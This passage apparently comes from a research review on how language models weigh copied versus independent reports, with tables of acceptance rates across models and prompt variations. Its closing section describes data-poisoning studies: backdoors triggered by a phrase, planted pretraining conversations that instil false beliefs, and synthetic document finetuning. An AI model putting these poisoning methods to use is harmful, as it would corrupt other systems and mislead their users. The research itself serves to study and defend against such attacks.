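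This differs from the results of Wan and colleagues, who found that adding references did little to make a paragraph more convincing. The newer models may respond more to signs of rigour, or an account of how someone obtained a figure may be more persuasive than a list of references. The experiment also limits what anyone can conclude from Schuster and colleagues' repeated tables, because a detailed report can prevail over several bare ones. But Pradhan and Goley never showed the same message twice, so their experiment didn't test whether the analyst would have kept that influence if the bank's figure had appeared four times.

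## Do models tell copies from separate reports?

A model that recognised copies would give the bank's figure the same weight whether it appeared once or four times. Metales and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whether models do this. They varied the reports printed above each of their 80 false claims about invented people, such as the one about Ta Tasken's birthplace. Some prompts had a single one-line report. Others had three, five or ten reports with identical text, each from a different invented newspaper. In another version, three newspapers made the same claim in different words.

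None of the four models was a leading one when the test was run in late 2026. Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and phi4 (14 billion) are small models that the researchers ran in compressed form. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro are older commercial models from Google. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted as true.

| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 3 wordings |
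|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% | 100% |

Two extra copies changed the small models' answers on most of the 80 claims. Llama 3.2 switched from False to True on 52 claims and phi4 on 55, and neither switched from True to False on any. Gemini Flash accepted a single report 93% of the time, so copies could add very little. We can't tell from its high scores whether it discounts copies.

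Gemini Pro looks less swayed by copies when it must answer True or False, but that format hides part of the effect. With three copies, it accepted 22 claims that it had rejected after one report and rejected 12 that it had accepted, a net rise that is not statistically significant. It had already answered True to most claims after one report, which left few for the copies to change. When it could also answer Unsure, it accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three different wordings.

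The format can also exaggerate an effect. Because the 80 claims are so alike, a small rise in credence could change most of a model's answers at once. A jump from 6% to 71% therefore doesn't mean that Llama 3.2's credence rose by 65 points.

The reports had less influence when the claims contradicted something well known. phi4 accepted 7% of such claims with no report, 24% with three copies and 25% with three wordings. For Gemini Pro, the figures were 6%, 16% and 31%. The models accepted genuine updates to known facts about as rarely, so they were less likely to accept anything that conflicted with their training, whether or not it was true.

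The models were not necessarily wrong to accept more claims after three copies. Each report was one short sentence, and three reporters who had separately checked where Ta Tasken was born could easily have written the same one. Identical wording would be much stronger evidence of copying in full-length articles. The researchers therefore also varied the information in the prompt about where the reports came from, which is a better test of whether the models count sources.

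### Outlets, notes and famous names

The next table covers these variations. Every row after the first has three reports.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Copies, with a note that they are independent | 75% | 84% | 95% | 69% |
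| Copies, with a note that they are one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Copies, with a table of their origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| Three wordings, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |
| Copies from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69% | 55% | 100% | 50% |

When all three copies came from one newspaper, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims. It had evidently responded to the number of newspapers (a majority effect) rather than to the repeated text. phi4 responded to both, with acceptance rising 41 points when one outlet repeated the claim and another 28 when the copies came from three outlets.

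In Schuster and colleagues' tables, by contrast, repetition accounted for most of the effect, and a second username added only 3.9 points. Both results may be right, because their models had to choose between two conflicting answers, whereas these models saw only one side. Neither counting repetitions nor counting names works for wire stories, because many newspapers print the same story under their own names.

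A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model. Gemini Pro accepted 69% of the claims when given copies with this note, but all of them when given three different wordings without the note. Varying the wording therefore influenced it more than stating that the reports were independent.

The opposite note described the three reports as reprints of a single wire story. It had no effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4, but Gemini Flash's acceptance fell from 100% to 79%, and Gemini Pro's fell to zero.

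Metales and colleagues also tried a table that listed each report's outlet and original source, with the same wire-story number in every row. The table contained no advice on how to count the reports, but it reduced acceptance in Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash more than the note did. The table had no effect on phi4 either.

When the copies came from Reuters, AP and BBC News instead of invented newspapers, phi4 and Gemini Pro accepted fewer claims. Both models still accepted at least 95% of differently worded reports from the same three organisations, so the drop was probably not because the models had never seen these organisations mention the invented people. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rivals looked suspicious. If so, these two models can count matching text against a claim, although they seldom did so when the newspapers were unfamiliar.

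### Gemini Pro's over-correction

Three reprints of one wire story contain about as much evidence as one report. If anything, they deserve slightly more credence than one line in an unknown newspaper, because an agency sent the story out and three editors chose to print it, just as a forecaster's followers can be evidence of the forecaster's quality. Gemini Pro accepted 64% of the same claims after a single report without a note. If the note had only stopped it from counting the reprints separately, it should have accepted about 64% again. But with the note it accepted none, whether it saw three copies or ten, and it also rejected every true claim about invented people.

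Metales and colleagues conclude that Gemini Pro treated the note as a warning and did not use it to count sources. The model's acceptance fell when a note gave reason for doubt but did not rise when a note gave reason for confidence. This is the safer mistake for a filter meant to keep out false claims, but it also means that an accurate note about a shared origin can lead the model to reject true news.

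The over-correction looks much smaller when the model can answer Unsure. In that format, Gemini Pro accepted 11% of claims after one report and answered Unsure to the rest. After three copies labelled as such by the note, it answered Unsure to all of them. The difference in acceptance was therefore 11 points, compared with 64 in the True/False format. Much of the apparent disbelief was probably uncertainty that the model had to express as False.

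Gemini Flash also over-corrected, and much more when there were many copies. It accepted 93% of the claims after one report. With the note, it accepted 79% after three copies and 20% after ten, even though ten reprints of one story are no weaker as evidence than three.

### Why ten copies persuade less than three

Llama 3.2 and phi4 both accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. A cautious reader might do the same, because a long run of unanimous reports can be a sign that one party wrote them all. The researchers tested two of the simpler explanations for the models' results.

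The first possible explanation is that longer prompts confuse small models. One test used a prompt with three copies and seven reports about other subjects, which made it as long as a prompt with ten copies. phi4 still accepted 93% of the claims, so length does not explain its drop in acceptance. Llama 3.2 accepted only 40%, close to its 44% after ten copies, so its drop may have little to do with repetition.

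The second is that the limit on answer length cut off some of phi4's answers. When given many reports, the model sometimes began writing out reasoning and reached the limit before it answered True or False. The researchers counted these cases as not accepted. Without them, phi4's acceptance after ten copies rises from 50% to 61%, still well below 90%. The limit therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the fall.

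The rest could be suspicion, but phi4 might also handle ten identical lines badly because they are unusual. A properly suspicious model should accept no more claims after ten copies than after one report, but phi4 still accepted more than twice as many. Gemini Pro's acceptance did not fall.

In the control for length, Gemini Pro accepted 99% of the claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports, compared with 76% when it was given the three copies alone. The higher figure is close to the rate for three different wordings. Perhaps the model detects identical sentences when they are next to each other but not when they are spread among other text. Real search results are mixed in this way, so Gemini Pro's lower acceptance of neighbouring copies may not help much in practice.

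### Counting rewrites as new evidence

Models can also count a rewrite as further evidence even though it adds no information, an error called semantic overcounting. Gemini Pro seemed to do this when it accepted all 80 claims after being given three wordings of each, but the prompt gave no sign that the reports shared an origin. Three independent reports would have looked the same and would have been strong evidence.

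The prompts with a note identifying the reports as rewrites of one story are a fairer test. A model that counted them as one source would have accepted about as many claims as it did after one report. phi4 accepted 99%, compared with 21% after one report, and Llama 3.2 accepted 57%, compared with 6%, so both overcounted heavily. Gemini Flash accepted 97%, but it had already accepted 93% after one report, so overcounting could have raised its rate only slightly. Gemini Pro accepted 36%, again less than after one report. Rewording still weakened the note's effect on Gemini Pro, which had accepted nothing when the note accompanied identical copies.

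Measuring exactly how much weight a model gave each rewrite requires a problem with a known correct probability, which acceptance rates alone don't provide. *Copies or Sources?* by Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) uses such a problem. Shao and colleagues describe the paper as a study of models that combine messages in a multi-agent system. The evidence comes from sensors whose errors are independent, so Bayes' rule gives an exact answer, and restating a reading should not change it. Gao and colleagues also test summaries written by a model, but they have no exact answer for those.

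Shao and colleagues report that results in this kind of study depend on the model and the setting. They also report that statements about sources in the prompts used by Gao and colleagues could make models give less weight to documents that were not copies. The reduction was 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, which is at most about a fifth of the 0.62 that an independent report is worth if it is right 65% of the time. Gemini Pro made the same kind of error, but a much larger one, in response to the wire-story note.

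*When Repetition Becomes Evidence* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, studies semantic overcounting in systems where several agents retrieve documents. Shao and colleagues list it among the studies that found overcounting.

### When the prompt identifies each report's origin

Most tests on newer models state where each report came from, so they show whether a model can use that information. Using it is easier than working it out from the reports themselves.

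In one part of their test, Zhang and colleagues separated three changes that usually happen together on the web. For example, if a messenger passes on a record that a package is in room B, the researchers could repeat the message, add a second messenger who passes on the same record, or have the second messenger pass on a different record, which is the only change that adds independent evidence.

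Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, responded almost as it should. Repeating the message changed its choices by 2.0 percentage points, and adding a second messenger with the same record changed them by 5.7. Giving the second messenger a separate record instead of a shared one changed them by 58.7 points, compared with 75.0 for GPT-5.4 and 42.3 for GPT-6 Sol.

GPT-6 Sol's result corrects the earlier finding that independence moved its choices by only 0.7 points. That figure came from a test that also varied how reliable the sources had been. GPT-6 Sol can evidently use information about independence, but it does so far more in some situations than in others.

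The artificial world of Shao and colleagues provides a stricter check, because the prompt includes everything needed to calculate the exact probability. When all the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without advice on how to count. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave too much weight to reports that were certain to match because they came from one source, even though its prompt stated how strongly the reports depended on each other. Its average squared error in that case was at least 0.03, equivalent to being 17 percentage points off on every question.

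Small open models can almost entirely miss the difference between a copied report and a separate one. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini to estimate probabilities from chains of reports. They then compared pairs of prompts in which the same author reported the same result, but one report passed on an earlier observation and the other described a new one. Each model's answers to the two prompts should have differed by the new observation's value as evidence. The difference was only about 3% of the correct size for Qwen and 7% for Phi.

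Huang and colleagues also added eight reports in a row that only passed on existing evidence. These should have changed nothing, but they moved the two models' log-odds by an average of 1.0 and 1.1, which is more than the effect one and a half independent reports of 65% reliability should have. Each added report quoted the model's own previous answer, so the models may have been reacting to those numbers as well as to the repetition. The models' size alone doesn't explain why they failed to separate old observations from new ones, since the same two models showed more than three quarters of the correct difference after a different kind of training.

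A model can also recognise that reports share an origin and then fail to use that information. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tests this with medical evidence, where a single clinical trial may lead to several papers. In one request, the model must identify how a new report relates to the evidence it already has, and in a separate request it must combine the evidence into a judgement. Models that could identify two reports of the same trial still treated the second as independent corroboration.

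## Do models discount reports once they are told of a shared origin?

Some models discount reports that share an origin, and the best do so almost perfectly when the prompt states exactly how much the reports depend on one another. When the only sign of a shared origin is a trial number or a line about who passed on a message, a model may detect the connection and still count the reports separately.

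To discount repeated reports, a model therefore has to recognise that they share an origin and give them less weight for that reason. Metales and colleagues told the models about the shared origin in their note about a single wire story, yet the four models still accepted from 0% to 82% of the claims. A final answer alone can't show which ability is missing, so researchers either state the origin outright or ask about it in a separate request.

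### A test with nothing left to infer

In each of Shao and colleagues' 2,976 cases, the prompt states which of the six reports come from which of the two sources, so the models do not have to recognise a shared origin themselves. The prompt also gives a starting probability for the hidden fact (0.25, 0.50 or 0.75), how reliable one report is, and how strongly the errors of reports from one source are correlated.

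Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but two cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. When three reports from one source agreed and their errors were partly correlated, both models gave the reports the weight that probability theory requires, with an error of at most 0.002 times the weight of one independent report.

Rewording did not mislead these two models either. In 240 further cases, the researchers replaced one report with a new report from the same source, a word-for-word copy of an earlier one, or a paraphrase of it. Both models adjusted their answers by the right amount for the new report and treated the copy and the paraphrase almost identically. Every line carried the ID of the report it derived from, so the models did not have to detect the paraphrase from its wording.

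Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of correlation. When three reports were certain to match, and so should have counted as one, it weighed them as 2.9 reports. But it also weighed three fully independent reports as 3.9, so ignoring dependence can't be its only problem. These weights are averages fitted to all of Haiku's answers, which didn't follow any simple rule closely.

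OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake. In 53% of its answers, it repeated the starting probability, giving the reports no weight. At the two intermediate correlations, it gave three agreeing reports less weight than a single report deserves. Two older open models resembled Haiku. When three reports were certain to match, Qwen2.5-32B gave them the weight of 3.4 reports and Gemma-3-27B the weight of 5.5.

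### When counting each source once makes answers worse

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested telling models to use only the earliest original report from each source, treat it as right 65% of the time and ignore the source's other reports. Opus and Sol followed these instructions exactly. When errors were uncorrelated, their answers went from almost exact to about 21 percentage points off.

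The instruction did this damage because it discards evidence. When the correlation is zero in this artificial world, the source is always right and errors arise independently in each report. Imagine a chief engineer who never makes a mistake, and journalists who each have a 35% chance of mishearing him. The journalists share a source, but their mistakes are unrelated, so each article counts in full.

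Suppose three journalists interview one such engineer and all write that the filter works. Three others interview a second engineer, and two write that it works while one writes that it doesn't. Together, the five favourable articles and one unfavourable article carry the same weight as four independent favourable reports, which raises a reader's credence from 0.50 to 0.92. A reader who follows the instruction uses only the first article about each engineer. If both are favourable, credence rises to 0.78. If the first article about the second engineer is the unfavourable one, the two cancel out and credence stays at 0.50.

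When reports from one source are certain to match, the same instruction is correct, because the second and third reports add no information. Haiku had been counting them almost as if they were independent, and the instruction nearly eliminated its error. Opus and Sol made almost no errors even without the instruction. The table gives typical errors in percentage points (the square root of the average squared error).

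| Correlation of errors | Opus and Sol, told to count once | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, told to count once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| 1 (certain to match) | 0 | 18 | 3 |

With the instruction, Haiku's errors were close to those of Opus and Sol because all three models applied the same rule and made the errors built into it. Opus and Sol had already been doing at least as well as the rule at every level of correlation, so the instruction did not help them. It helped Haiku once the correlation was high enough that Haiku's own method was worse than the rule.

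How closely a model followed the instruction is therefore a poor guide to whether it benefited. Luna hardly followed it. In the 744 cases with independent reports, Luna gave the instructed answer 165 times, and in 164 of those cases that answer was just the starting probability. Its typical error still fell from 28 points to 25, apparently because the instruction made it repeat the starting probability less often. At the other three correlations, Luna's gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

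Part of the loss comes from this version of the rule, which uses only each source's earliest report, so one early mistake can override two later reports. A rule that took the majority of each source's reports would still count each source once, but its typical error with independent reports would be 14 points instead of 21.

Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, telling the model that copies add nothing, that other reports from one source add an amount that depends on how they arose, and that it should avoid counting either too much or too little. The note did almost no harm to any of the four commercial models, but it helped little. Haiku's typical error on reports that were certain to match fell only from 18 points to 17. Listing the reports under a heading for each source made little difference on average.

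### Several papers from one clinical trial

One clinical trial can produce separate papers on its main results, side effects, subgroups and later follow-up, all based on the same patients. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* uses 14 medical claims to test whether five models treat such papers as separate confirmations.

One claim is that the drug erenumab reduces how often people have migraines. The model first sees passages from a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then have two papers they can add: a later analysis of STRIVE, and the main report of ARISE, a different trial. In the recognition task, the model sees both papers and picks the one that adds independent evidence. In the judgement task, a separate request with no memory of the first, the model sees the original passages and only one of the two papers. It assesses the claim and marks whether the new paper independently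 corroborates it.

GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, got the recognition task right in all 30 requests on the three claims designed to test shared origin, with five requests per claim in each order. But in the judgement task, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration all five times on each claim. It did not make this error with exact repeats, which it treated as duplicates or as no change in all 45 requests across nine claims.

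However, the recognition prompt defined independence and explained that a follow-up or secondary analysis of the same trial doesn't qualify, while the basic judgement prompt gave no definition. GPT-5.5 may have taken "independent corroboration" to mean support from another paper. If so, it misread the label but did not necessarily misjudge the evidence.

A later test counts somewhat against that explanation. For a claim about kidney disease, the researchers added either the fact that the new paper came from the same trial or a general rule that such papers can't corroborate one another. With either addition, GPT-5.5 did not mark the paper as corroboration in any of the five requests. If the model had simply misunderstood the label, the fact alone should not have helped so much. It seems the model could use the connection between the papers when told about it, but did not look for it on its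 own.

Instructing the model to group papers by trial also worked. On two further claims, about early HIV treatment and cancer immunotherapy, GPT-5.5 had marked the same-trial paper as corroboration in four of five requests. With the instruction, it never did so, and it still counted papers from separate trials as corroboration every time. The model can still use details from every paper, which avoids the main drawback of telling it to ignore everything after a source's first report.

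Qwen3-4B, a small open model, failed differently. It also recognised the shared trial in every request on the first three claims, but it kept marking the same-trial paper as corroboration after the researchers stated the connection, gave it the rule or told it to group papers by trial. It marked papers from separate trials the same way, so it may have been treating any supportive new paper as independent. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B had trouble recognising the shared trial. On these claims they were right in five of ten requests, the score a model would get by always choosing the same position.

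The study is small. Five identical requests show whether a model is consistent on one claim, but they aren't five separate tests. The small models also often broke the required answer format, so 28% of Llama's answers were unusable and some comparisons had no data. A mark for independent corroboration doesn't measure how much the second paper changed the model's credence. A later analysis of the same patients can contain longer follow-up or a new outcome, which may justify an increase in a reader's confidence.

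### Messages, messengers and records

Zhang and colleagues tested repeated messages, extra messengers and separate records. They also asked each model to match the messages to the records, so their results show both whether a model recognised a shared record and how much it used that information.

The table covers the 300 most tightly controlled of the 500 scenarios. The last three columns show how far, in percentage points, each of three successive changes moved the models' choices. A minus sign means a move in the opposite direction. Only the last change adds evidence.

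| Model | Matched messages to records | Message repeated | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.2% | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.4% | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

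All six models matched messages to records almost perfectly, but they used that information very differently. GPT-5.4 responded almost only to a separate record. The two changes that added no evidence moved Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 27.0 points in total, as much as the separate record did. GPT-6 Sol became less likely to accept a message when the same messenger repeated it, even though one repeat from a messenger who only passes on records is no reason for doubt.

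A model that can choose between only two answers may use evidence correctly without changing its choice. This explains why independence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points in a different part of the test, where both sources had been right in either seven or four of eight earlier cases. With two possible answers, four out of eight is no better than chance, so a second report adds nothing. With seven out of eight, a single report may already settle the choice. A careful reader might therefore choose the same answer whether the records were shared or separate.

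GPT-6 Sol behaved much like that reader. Improving both sources from four to seven correct reports moved its choices by 94.3 points. Claude Opus 4.7's choices are harder to defend, because independence affected them more when the sources were no better than a coin toss than when they were reliable. The effect should be smaller for uninformative sources, since agreement between them provides no evidence.

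The restated facts and rule that made two Qwen models rely more on sources' records also changed how three Qwen models weighed sources' independence. Just before the question, Zhang and colleagues inserted the facts in prose, in a list, or in a list followed by the rule, which warned that repeated reports of the same evidence are not independent corroboration. As a control, they inserted only irrelevant text of similar length. The next table shows how much a separate record then shifted the models' choices across all 500 scenarios.

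| Inserted text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 59.4 | 28.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 30.0 | 65.6 | 42.6 |
| Facts in prose | 14.4 | 44.8 | 14.8 |
| Facts in a list | 36.2 | 54.2 | 25.4 |
| List and rule | 58.2 | 73.4 | 44.8 |

Restating the facts in prose made all three models respond less to a separate record, even though the restatement included where each report came from. The rule produced the largest response in every model. But in Qwen3.6-27B the irrelevant text produced nearly as large a response, so the rule can't explain the whole improvement over the original prompt. The clearest evidence that the rule helped comes from Qwen3.5-9B, where the irrelevant text did not raise the response.

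### The same words in one record or four

A developer who knows that several pages share an origin can merge them before giving them to the model, so the model doesn't have to detect the connection or adjust for it. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* examines what happens when the developer groups the pages wrongly. Splitting one document into several records usually increases its influence, while merging separate sources usually reduces theirs.

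The researchers took passages from four separate sources that supported the same answer to a yes-or-no question. They presented the passages either as four records or as one, with the same 160 words in the same order. Merging the passages into one record lowered the probability of that answer by 9 to 32 percentage points in four small open models. Wrongly splitting one document had raised it by 10 to 33 points, so the two mistakes have effects of about the same size in these models.

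Correct merging can preserve the information in the extra pages. When the researchers expanded a record from one 40-word passage to four different passages from the same document, the probability of the answer it supported rose by 3 to 30 points. This is reasonable because a longer extract can include facts missing from the first passage. A developer who kept only the first passage would lose those facts, much as models lost the later reports when Shao and colleagues told them to count each source once.

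Even when the number of groups is correct, the reports may be grouped incorrectly. Suppose a search returns two pages based on the manufacturer's press release and two based on the university laboratory's report. Pairing each manufacturer page with a laboratory page also produces two groups, but each group mixes the two sources. The researchers prove that a method may reach opposite conclusions from two groupings with the same number of groups, even if it limits how much each group can contribute.

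The effect of merging is also less predictable than those ranges suggest. A stricter test with invented products kept the headings and prompt length the same. Merging four independent sources lowered their influence by 3 to 16 points in three of the models, but raised it by 4 points in Qwen3-8B. That 4-point rise is the average of a 41-point drop with the records in one order and a 50-point rise with the order reversed. The layout clearly affected Qwen3-8B, but a developer could not use it to control how much each source counts.

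In this study, the people who prepared the records grouped the passages, so the models never had to work out which ones belonged together. The headings that Shao and colleagues added had much less effect, perhaps because each report stayed on its own line with its source already labelled. The two studies also used different models, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered.

### What separates success from failure

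Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol discounted dependent reports almost perfectly, while GPT-5.5 counted one clinical trial twice. The studies differ in how much the prompt disclosed, how strong the model was, how much it reasoned, and whether it had to work out the shared origin, any of which could explain the different results.

Shao and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of disclosure. They reran 998 of their cases with one of four verbal descriptions in place of the exact figures for dependence. Opus and Sol had been within 0.001 of the exact probability in all 998 cases, but in the rerun they were that close in only 319 and 435, respectively. Much of that drop was unavoidable, since nobody can calculate an exact answer without the figures. Opus still came fairly close. At a correlation of 0.3, it gave three agreeing reports the weight of 1.86 independent ones, when the correct weight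 was 1.70. The figures therefore seem necessary for an exact discount but not for an approximate one. The wording of the prompt was not the only change, because the rerun took place later and Opus ran through a different service.

Nobody has separated the effects of model strength from those of reasoning. In the main experiment, Opus and Sol reasoned at a low setting before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, so their results could reflect either difference. In the messenger scenarios, Qwen3.8-27B responded to a separate record much less than Qwen3.5-27B did, which doesn't suggest that newer models are always better at using the independence of sources. But those scenarios measured changes in choices, which don't show which model was more accurate.

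Some direct evidence suggests that reasoning helps. In another rerun of the 998 cases, Shao and colleagues told the models not to show their reasoning. Haiku's average answer fell from 189 tokens to 15, and it came within 0.001 of the exact probability in 75 cases, down from 375. Haiku had evidently been working through some of the calculations in its visible answer, even with its separate reasoning mode turned off. Of these studies, this rerun comes closest to comparing one model with more and less reasoning, though here too the date of the run changed along with the prompt.

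GPT-5.5 made its mistake with clinical trials even at a medium reasoning setting, but corrected it when the researchers told it that the papers came from one trial. People who show correlation neglect often need a similar reminder. GPT-5.5 therefore probably failed because it did not apply the connection between the papers without a reminder. This evidence comes from one claim about kidney disease, which the researchers chose to examine after seeing the main results. Qwen3-4B made the same mistake even with the reminder, so it could not reliably use the information.

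The models in these experiments had little need to work out for themselves which reports shared an origin. Shao and colleagues labelled every report with its origin, the medical passages came with trial registration numbers, and Zhang and colleagues described who had passed on which record. Huang and colleagues trained their models on reports whose origins were already known, and treat finding those origins as a separate problem. A home-improvement site that paraphrases a press release usually doesn't say so, so a model that discounts labelled copies perfectly could still count that page as a new source.

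## Does repetition in training data have the same effect?

Repeating a false claim in training data can also make a language model assert it, which then affects conversations with every user, not just one conversation. Training also removes most of the information the model would need to notice that the repetitions share an origin. A model that rejects a document because of its disclaimer when reading it may still absorb the document's claim when trained on the same text.

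### How a claim enters the weights

Developers first train a language model on text that comes largely from the web, a stage called pretraining. They then teach the model to follow instructions and behave like an assistant, a stage called post-training.

Suppose the pretraining text includes all five filter pages, and each page answers the question about lead with "yes" or "no". Training reduces the model's loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives "yes" a probability of *q*, its average loss on the five answers is

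−0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *q* is 0.8, the share of pages that answer yes. The formula doesn't depend on where a page got its information, so two newspapers that printed the press release count as much as two laboratories would. A real model also learns from everything else in the collection, so it won't match the share exactly.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes standard pretraining as giving the model each document with only a marker showing where it starts. The model can then tell sources apart only by clues in the text itself, such as a byline or the style of writing. It could learn to treat sources differently if the training data included the source of each document.

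Developers can add information about each page's source to the training text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's web address in front of its text for the first 90% of training, and the models learned faster. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the addresses helped mainly by grouping pages from the same site. However, the two newspapers have different addresses, so adding them would make the copies of the press release look more independent than they are.

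### When frequency favours the truth

Learning from frequency works better when mistakes are independent. Suppose four reporters give the correct price of the filter and four others each make a different mistake. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct price a probability of 0.5 and each wrong price 0.125. The correct price would be the most likely answer even if the model had no tendency to favor true claims. If the four mistaken reporters had all copied one wrong price, that price would also have a probability of 0.5.

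*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether training adds anything to this advantage. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability the models gave the correct solution with the total probability they gave all the wrong solutions his generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

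When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters modestly preferred correct solutions, giving them 59.0% of the time. Three smaller models had no such preference. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the largest of these models gave the correct solution 48.8% of the time. This was below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter.

The main result did not hold for every consistent error. With a different false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem, the correct share was 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference. The models are also tiny, and mathematics has regularities that product claims lack. Still, the main result suggests that training offers little protection against a falsehood repeated in the same form everywhere, such as one in a widely copied press release.

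### Overwriting facts a model already knows

Churina and colleagues tested whether repeated falsehoods could displace existing knowledge. They chose 52 established facts and paired each with a plausible false answer, such as hockey players hitting a ball instead of a puck. They wrote both versions in several styles, including news, encyclopedia and forum posts, then continued training finished Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on different mixtures of the two.

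When a tenth of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. When half was false, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time. When 90% or more was false, every model gave it more than 55% of the time, and the largest did so about 64% of the time. The share of unclear answers stayed fairly steady, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones. The detailed results show rates above 55% only at the two highest proportions of false text, although the paper's summary suggests that half is enough.

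A model's preference often stayed stable for a long time and then shifted quickly to the false answer. When all the text was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. Each step covered four short texts, so the model had seen fewer than 80 texts per fact on average. A developer who tested the model shortly before a shift could easily conclude that the false text was having no effect.

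The training text contained only statements about the tested facts, so a false share of 10% means one false statement for every nine true ones. It doesn't mean that a tenth of everything the model was ever trained on was false. Reaching even that share for the capital of France would require competing with an enormous number of correct pages, whereas a manufacturer may have written nearly all the pages about its new water filter.

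Such narrow training also damaged the models. Early on, they could justify a false answer coherently, but later their explanations turned into fragments and repetitive loops. Their scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell sharply, much more than after similar training without false text. When the researchers asked the questions in Russian instead of English, the models gave fewer correct answers than before, but more of their errors were unclear answers and fewer repeated the false answer from the training text.

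### Does the share or the number of documents matter?

If a developer doubles the amount of ordinary text in the training data, a fixed set of false documents makes up half as large a share. Larger training sets would therefore weaken the false documents' effect on the model if that effect depended on their share of the data, but not if it depended on their number.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered for one kind of attack. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents designed to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In this case, the behaviour was responding with gibberish.

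The backdoor worked in every model with 250 such documents, but not with 100. The largest model was still vulnerable even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model on its standard amount of text.

Souly and colleagues did not test beliefs, so their result doesn't show that 250 pages can convince any model that a filter removes lead. Ordinary documents offer little or no evidence about what should follow an artificial trigger phrase, so almost nothing contradicts the planted documents. Every page that states the truth about a well-known fact contradicts a false claim about it, and a larger collection usually contains more of those pages. A backdoor also leaves the model's answers to ordinary questions unchanged, whereas a false belief should affect them. The result may apply better to obscure subjects, where more web text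 adds few pages that contradict the false claim.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, did test beliefs that needed no trigger. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from planted conversations. These favoured one product over another or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as whether Texas is larger than California. The effect was still measurable after post-training. The planted text came to about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as much as in the 250 backdoor documents. But the researchers chose this amount, and less may be enough to instil a belief.

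### What varied wording adds

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied a more deliberate way to implant beliefs, called synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and other documents that take a false claim for granted. The researchers then continue training another model on these documents. In the main experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents and as many ordinary web pages. One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

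These documents all derive from one invented description. Slocum and colleagues varied how much the documents differed while keeping the total at 40,000. In the least varied set, every document was a paraphrase of the description. These paraphrases were enough to make the model repeat the claim when asked directly, and more variety added little. But more variety made the model much better at applying the claim to related questions, such as estimating the maintenance costs of bakery ovens.

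Exact repetition could replace some of the variety. The researchers kept the amount of training fixed but used fewer documents and repeated them more. This worked about as well as training on more documents when the claims were plausible, but less well when they contradicted basic knowledge. Agreement with one such claim fell from 80% to 50% when the number of distinct documents fell from 40,000 to 2,000.

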